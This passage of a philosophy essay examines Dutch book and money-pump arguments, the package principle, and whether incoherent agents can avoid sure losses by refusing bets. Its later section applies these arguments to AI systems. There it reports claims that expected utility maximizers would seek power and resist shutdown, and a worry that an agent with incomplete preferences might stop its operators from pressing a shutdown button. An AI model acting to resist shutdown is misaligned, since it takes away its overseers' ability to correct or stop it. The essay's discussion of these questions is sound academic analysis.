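Armendt answers that dollars don't measure everything at stake, since the bets also put a cab ride and a walk home at risk. He proposes using payoffs in units of value instead. If the man still won't take both bets because a double loss matters more to him than two single losses, he should also object to doubling the stake on one bet. But almost everyone who talks about credences assumes that a person's credence in rain stays the same whether one dollar or two depends on it. Armendt concludes that the usual reasons for rejecting the package principle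 are also reasons for rejecting the idea of a credence that guides action. He admits that this argument covers only packages worth less than the sum of their parts. About packages worth more, he says only that critics have not shown them to be common.

His reply works against the man at the bus stop but not against the rain agent. She isn't afraid of a double loss, because exactly one of her bets will win. She can value a $2 bet on rain at exactly twice what she pays for a $1 bet. Her only reason for valuing the pair at $1 is that it pays $1 in every case, and that value is less than the sum of the two prices only because her credences add up to 1.2. She and the probabilist disagree about whether that could ever be a good reason.

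Maher also had doubts about the phrase "other things being equal". If a credence justifies a price only under certain conditions, a set of prices may be defective because those conditions fail. In the cab case, the beliefs that justified each bet may be sound, but losing one bet changes what the man would give up by losing the other.

### Simple agents

In his 2001 paper, Christensen accepts that the 1996 argument left this phrase too vague, and he removes it. He applies the argument to what he calls simple agents, who value only money, and value it positively and linearly. A simple agent with credence 2/3 in a proposition should regard as fair a bet that wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $2 if it is false.

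Simple agents also avoid what Christensen calls value interference, where one bet changes how much another's payoff is worth. He would value a roast duck highly now, but would value a second one much less if he already had a duck. For a simple agent, the millionth dollar is worth as much as the first. Christensen thinks bets that are acceptable individually should be acceptable together when there is no such interference. So if a simple agent's beliefs sanction each price in a set that allows a sure loss, those beliefs are defective.

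This excludes the bus fare and every other ordinary reason for treating a package differently from its parts, but it doesn't directly refute an agent who says that her two credences of 0.6 are reason enough. Christensen acknowledges that one could challenge the premise this way, and he bases the premise on a general intuition that beliefs ought to fit together. He thinks the intuition would appeal to people who have no view about whether the probabilities of exclusive propositions add up, so it doesn't presuppose the additivity axiom. That seems right, but a critic could share the intuition and still ask why fitting together requires additivity.

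Christensen uses hypothetical simple agents as a diagnostic device because their simple values make the fault in incoherent beliefs easy to see. He finds no reason to think that those values create the fault, so he concludes that incoherent beliefs have the same fault in people with ordinary values, and even in beings with no preferences.

Vineberg objects to this last step in an encyclopedia entry. Credences sanction bets only together with preferences, so the example shows at most that a simple agent's beliefs and preferences are defective in combination. The same beliefs might be harmless with different preferences.

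Christensen could reply that a simple agent with coherent credences has no such trouble, which suggests that the credences are to blame. But the trouble also disappears if the agent keeps her incoherent credences and loses her interest in money. To blame the beliefs alone, he must judge that the preferenceless agents were already making a mistake, and anyone who judges that hardly needs the bets. Vineberg concludes only that when credences guide evaluations in the usual way, incoherence makes a person's system of evaluation self-defeating, whether or not she bets. This leaves open whether rationality requires credences to guide evaluations at all.

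### Incoherence without exploitability

All these versions assume that a credence of 0.6 goes with a price of $0.60. Hedden's observation that the usual rule for expected gain doesn't always give that price therefore threatens the depragmatized argument as well. For the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, a $1 bet on rain at price *x* has an expected net gain of

0.6(1 − *x*) − 0.6*x*,

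which is zero when *x* = 0.5. She will pay at most $0.50 for each bet, or $1 for the pair, and the pair returns $1. Unlike Kyburg's agent, she rejects each $0.60 bet on its own merits, so the bookie can't exploit her even if she accepts the full package principle.

Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, work out who escapes in this way. If *b*(*A*) is an agent's credence in a proposition *A*, her expected value price for a $1 bet on it is

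*q*(*A*) = *b*(*A*) / (*b*(*A*) + *b*(not *A*)).

The formula applies only when the two credences do not sum to zero. An agent avoids every Dutch book at these prices if her credence in a contradiction is 0, her credences in a proposition and its negation never have opposite signs, and the resulting prices are additive. The rain agent meets these conditions if her credence in a contradiction is 0 and her credence in a tautology is nonzero.

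Other incoherent agents will still buy bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and an agent has credence 1/3 in each but only 1/2 that the winner is one of any given two. Her price for a bet that pays $1 if a given candidate wins is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2), or $0.40, so she pays $1.20 for bets on all three, which return $1 in total.

Whether an agent escapes a Dutch book has little to do with how reasonable their credences are. Someone with credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in the three candidates, whose credences in each proposition and its negation add up to 1, is almost coherent but can still be sold bets that guarantee a loss of a tenth of a cent. By contrast, Wroński and Godziszewski describe an agent who has credence −3 in a tautology and escapes.

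The first of two responses in Pettigrew's (2018) *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* is to let incoherent agents use either price. Their credences then permit a sure loss even if they don't require one, and Pettigrew thinks an ideally rational agent's credences would do neither.

Intuition doesn't clearly favour one rule over the other. Someone with credence 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation would pay up to £99 for a £100 bet on the proposition if her price matched her credence, which looks reckless when she is equally confident of winning and losing. But if Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and 0 that it won't, then by expected value she should pay anything up to £100 for a £100 bet on rain, just as she should if her credence in rain were 0.99. Surely she may refuse to pay £99 for a bet she thinks has a 1 per cent chance of winning.

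Pettigrew's second response accepts Hedden's rule but looks for a different problem. Suppose the rain agent has credence 1 in the tautology "rain or no rain". She can choose between $1.10 whatever the weather and a ticket that pays $1.00 if it rains and $0.98 if it doesn't. The sure payment has an expected value of 1 × $1.10, or $1.10. The ticket has an expected value of 0.6 × $1.00 + 0.6 × $0.98, or about $1.19. She therefore prefers the ticket, although it pays less whether or not it rains. This preference comes from a single comparison, without a bookie combining any bets.

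Pettigrew proves that an agent avoids all such preferences only if her credences are a probability function multiplied by a fixed number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Every other incoherent agent prefers some option to another that is better in every case. The table compares three agents, each with credence 0 in contradictions.

| Credences | Sure loss at matching prices? | Sure loss at expected value prices? | Prefers an option that is worse in every case? |
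|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 rain, 0.6 no rain, 1 in a tautology | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.4 rain, 0.4 no rain, 0.8 in a tautology | Yes | No | No |
| 1/3 in each of three candidates, 1/2 in each pair, 1 in a tautology | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To show that the agent in the middle row faces a sure loss, Pettigrew falls back on the matching price, but only for propositions whose negation has credence 0. Dima's case suggests that the matching price is correct for such propositions. The agent would then sell a bet on a tautology for £80, although the bet is certain to cost her £100.

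This result depends on how an incoherent agent calculates expected value. Pettigrew groups together the cases in which an option pays the same, so the agent values the sure payment using her credence in the tautology and the ticket using her credences in rain and no rain. If she used her credences in rain and no rain for both options, she would value the sure payment at $1.32 and choose it. Wroński and Godziszewski consider an agent who always calculates from her credences in the most specific possibilities. They reject this method because the payoff of a bet on a proposition depends on whether that proposition is true, though they call the point debatable.

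Kyburg's agent could also notice that $1.10 is better than the ticket whatever the weather, and take the money. She would then avoid the loss, as she did by declining the second bet. But this time she can't explain her choice by saying that each option was fine by itself and only the combination was bad. She has to disregard her own credences in a choice between two single options.

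## Refusing bets and coherence arguments about AI agents

Philosophers use Dutch books to ask whether incoherent agents are irrational. Some writers on AI safety use them, along with related arguments about preferences, to predict what very capable AI systems will be like. In what is called the coherence argument, they reason that an agent that breaks certain axioms wastes resources, and that a highly capable agent won't do so in any way people can see. They conclude that such an agent will look like an expected utility maximizer, which weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

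According to *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) by Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who criticises the coherence argument, its defenders typically go on to suggest that expected utility maximizers will seek power and resources and resist shutdown. This case for expecting dangerous behaviour is weaker if an agent can break the axioms and still avoid waste by turning down the wrong trades.

### Claims about beliefs and claims about preferences

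Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI risk, gives a detailed version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He relies on dominated strategies, which do strictly worse than some other strategy the agent could have followed. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a powerful machine would still look coherent to people because they wouldn't be able to spot its remaining mistakes. He describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

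Some of the demonstrations concern credences. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.04 apples, so it trades one apple for a guaranteed 0.8. The offer is a single trade, so the agent can't accept one bet and refuse the other. To refuse the trade, it must disregard its own credences, as Kyburg's agent must when she chooses between $1.10 and the ticket. As in that case, the result depends on how the agent calculates expected value. If it used a credence of 1 in "heads or not heads", it would value the offer at 0.8 apples and keep its apple.

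Yudkowsky also gives the standard Dutch book argument, in which the agent is a market-maker who will buy or sell any number of tickets at a posted price. This role requires the agent to satisfy all three of Kyburg's assumptions. Yudkowsky concedes that buying and selling at the same price is unwise in real life, because a better-informed customer can choose whether to buy or sell. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer.

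Other demonstrations concern preferences, and the simplest is a money pump. A customer prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She then accepts free swaps, first to onion and then to mushroom. She ends up with the slice she started with and one penny less.

The customer is never uncertain about anything, so coherent credences wouldn't have helped her. Thornley stresses that Dutch book arguments restrict only credences, whereas an expected utility maximizer also needs preferences of the right form. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences among lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with given probabilities, satisfy four conditions:

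- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative to both is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

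Losses don't appear in the theorem, but they do in Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky puts more weight. According to Wald's theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. Thornley replies that this theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Defenders of the coherence argument therefore need money pumps to support those assumptions, and a money pump depends on how the agent handles a series of offers.

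### Seeing the loss coming

Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) describes a series of bets that an agent can avoid by looking ahead. A woman is certain that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, and that if she had ten drinks, she would become certain that she could. She thinks there is an even chance that she will have them tonight. Her credences obey the probability axioms at every moment, but she expects to change them in a way she doesn't now endorse.

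A bookie offers her a bet this afternoon and will offer a second tonight if she drinks. The table gives the payoffs in units of utility.

| | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't drink | −1 | Not offered | −1 |
| She drinks and can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| She drinks and can't drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |

The first bet alone is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units by her present credences, so it looks attractive. If she drinks, she will be sure of winning the second bet and will take it. She then loses one unit on the two bets together, whatever happens.

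Maher, who credits the point to the philosopher Isaac Levi, replies that the drinker can predict all this. Taking the first bet will leave her one unit down and declining it will cost her nothing, so she declines. He compares the second bet to a tax on winnings, since such a tax can make it sensible to turn down a bet at odds one considers fair. Kyburg's agent could wait and refuse the last bet, but Maher's drinker has to refuse at the start because she can't rely on herself to refuse later.

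She avoids the sure loss only if the bookie makes no further offers after she declines. Skyrms (1993) points out in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* that the bookie could still make the later offer. In Maher's example, suppose he will offer her the second bet if she drinks, even if she has refused the first. She expects to accept it, and as she now judges it, she would then lose three units. The chance that she drinks is one half, so refusing the first bet has an expected cost of 1.5 units, while accepting it costs exactly one. She therefore takes the first bet, although she can see that a sure loss will follow.

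If the bookie shares her sober opinion about drinking and driving, he has reason to offer the second bet even if she refused the first, because he expects to profit from it either way. In Skyrms's own example, the agent learns from evidence by a nonstandard rule. Accepting and refusing the early bets have the same expected cost, so the opponent adds a small payment for each bet she takes. She then prefers to accept them, even though this guarantees a loss.

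Maher later answered, as Hájek's handbook chapter reports, that accepting a sure loss differs from choosing a dominated act, and that only choosing a dominated act is irrational. The drinker doesn't choose a dominated act this afternoon, because refusing the first bet would turn out better than accepting it if she stayed sober, but worse if she drank and couldn't drive safely. Refusing both bets would be better in every case, but she can't choose that now because she'll make the second decision while drunk. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, quotes Levi making a similar point in 2002, that such an agent pays a kind of tax for her attitudes but isn't irrational for doing so.

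That reply defends the agent's rationality but doesn't prevent her from losing money, and the loss matters more for a prediction about AI. If capable systems avoid losses because developers and markets eliminate those that don't, it makes little difference whether an agent can be rational despite the loss.

Rabinowicz shows that a money pump with persistent offers also works against a customer with foresight. Say each pizza swap costs a penny and there are at most three. If a refusal ends the offers, the customer can reason backwards. She knows she would accept the last swap, from onion to mushroom, so accepting the second would leave her with mushroom and three pennies poorer. She would rather have pineapple, so she stops after one swap.

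Now suppose the seller makes three offers in all, repeating any that she refuses. She will accept the last one whichever slice she is holding, since nothing comes after it. Working backwards, she would accept the second offer too. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with onion after two swaps, whereas accepting it leads to mushroom after three. She prefers mushroom to onion even if it costs a cent more, so she accepts every offer and gets her original slice back for three cents.

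Rabinowicz traces all these losses to deciding on each offer separately. An agent that could decide on the whole series at once would refuse it. He concludes that Dutch books and money pumps show at most that agents need coherence if they want to decide piecemeal. An AI agent might be able to commit to a plan more reliably than a person can. But a developer might run it as thousands of copies with no shared record of their trades, and it would then decide piecemeal on a scale no person does.

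### Declining trades when preferences have gaps

Thornley uses refusal to argue against the completeness condition. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

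The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It may swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer what it has. It may then swap the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album either, and so lose a dollar. But its preferences permitted these trades without requiring them. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

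This looks like Kyburg's agent declining the bet that would complete the book, but Thornley's agent is in a better position. If the bookie lowers the price of the second rain bet to $0.59, Kyburg's agent wants that bet on its own, and she has to overrule that judgement to avoid a sure loss of $0.19. Thornley's agent can't face this conflict. If it preferred some option to the album, and preferred the egg and the dollar to that option, then by transitivity it would prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, which it doesn't. So the agent doesn't positively want anything the policy forbids at that stage.

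The policy requires strict preferences to be transitive. The pizza customer could use it to stop at pineapple, because she likes onion less than the mushroom slice she gave up, but she would be refusing a swap she wanted. Thornley also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. If it doesn't, he blames any loss on its ignorance, not its preferences. That is a fair defence of the preferences, but an agent in a real market often won't know what is coming. An agent following the policy must also remember what it has turned down, and two agents with the same preferences but different histories may treat the same offer differently.

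The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money pumps for completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, but Thornley notes that the pumps for the last three assume complete preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. Wentworth had earlier argued otherwise, using the example of an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers with a formal rule. At each choice, the agent considers the plans its preferences currently allow and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that plans ahead using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about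 outcomes.

### Whether the agent ends up as a maximizer anyway

Each refusal narrows what the agent may do next, so the gaps in its preferences might close over time until it acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling, and studies it in agents that meet choices they hadn't foreseen. If the new choices involve only options that were already available, the agent's choices among acceptable options stay arbitrary. If they bring new options, some gaps can close in practice, but never all of them. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. It will then always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. These results assume transitive preferences and leave out chance events.

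For choices the agent does foresee, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks a direction arbitrarily. Once it starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along.

A commenter on Petersen's post objects that this only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent picks one of its permitted plans and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. The commenter fears that if the agent picks a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it will stop its operators from pressing it.

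The objection matters to anyone who has to deal with the agent after it has chosen. It gives less support to the coherence argument as a prediction, because the agent's preferences don't determine in advance which plan it will pick. An observer could describe its behaviour afterwards with a utility function, but a different utility function could have described the opposite behaviour.

Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) sets out this challenge, although its title states the opposite view. A traveller who flies away and comes home has paid to end up where she started, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. The pizza customer might likewise enjoy the swaps. If an agent may care about whole histories, calling it an expected utility maximizer rules out no behaviour. The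 coherence argument therefore yields predictions only if we assume something about what the agent wants, for instance that it cares about money and pizza but not about how it came to have them.

### Which AI systems can refuse

An automated market-maker has the least freedom to refuse bets. If its operator makes it honour every quote, in any quantity, a customer can exploit prices that violate the probability axioms. But the operator can let it quote a lower price for buying than for selling, as Kyburg's agents with one-sided odds do, and then its prices need not match a single probability.

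A trading agent that chooses its own trades can compare each offer with what it already holds and decline the one that would guarantee a loss. But if its developer is going to retrain it, its difficulty is closer to that of Maher's drinker, because the present version can't decide what the next version will accept. An opponent can wait until after the retraining to offer the trade that completes the loss.

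An agent that runs errands or manages a project usually has to make choices but doesn't have to post odds, like the homeowner deciding on fire insurance. Refusing bets does little to protect it from a mistake within a single choice, such as trading an apple for 0.8 apples.

A language model that only publishes forecasts makes no bets. If it gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, one can measure the incoherence by the 20 cents a trader would make from a Dutch book of one-dollar bets at those prices. That profit is hypothetical unless someone has to trade at the forecast prices.

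Scoring can penalise the incoherence without any bets. Suppose a grader penalises each forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The two forecasts of 0.6 receive a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not it rains. Two forecasts of 0.5 would have received 0.50. Declining bets doesn't remove the extra penalty, because the grader scores every forecast the model publishes.

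Outside a test, the loss may fall on someone other than the model. If the person planning a party relies on the model's two forecasts, she may reserve both the garden and the hall, and she then bears the sure loss.
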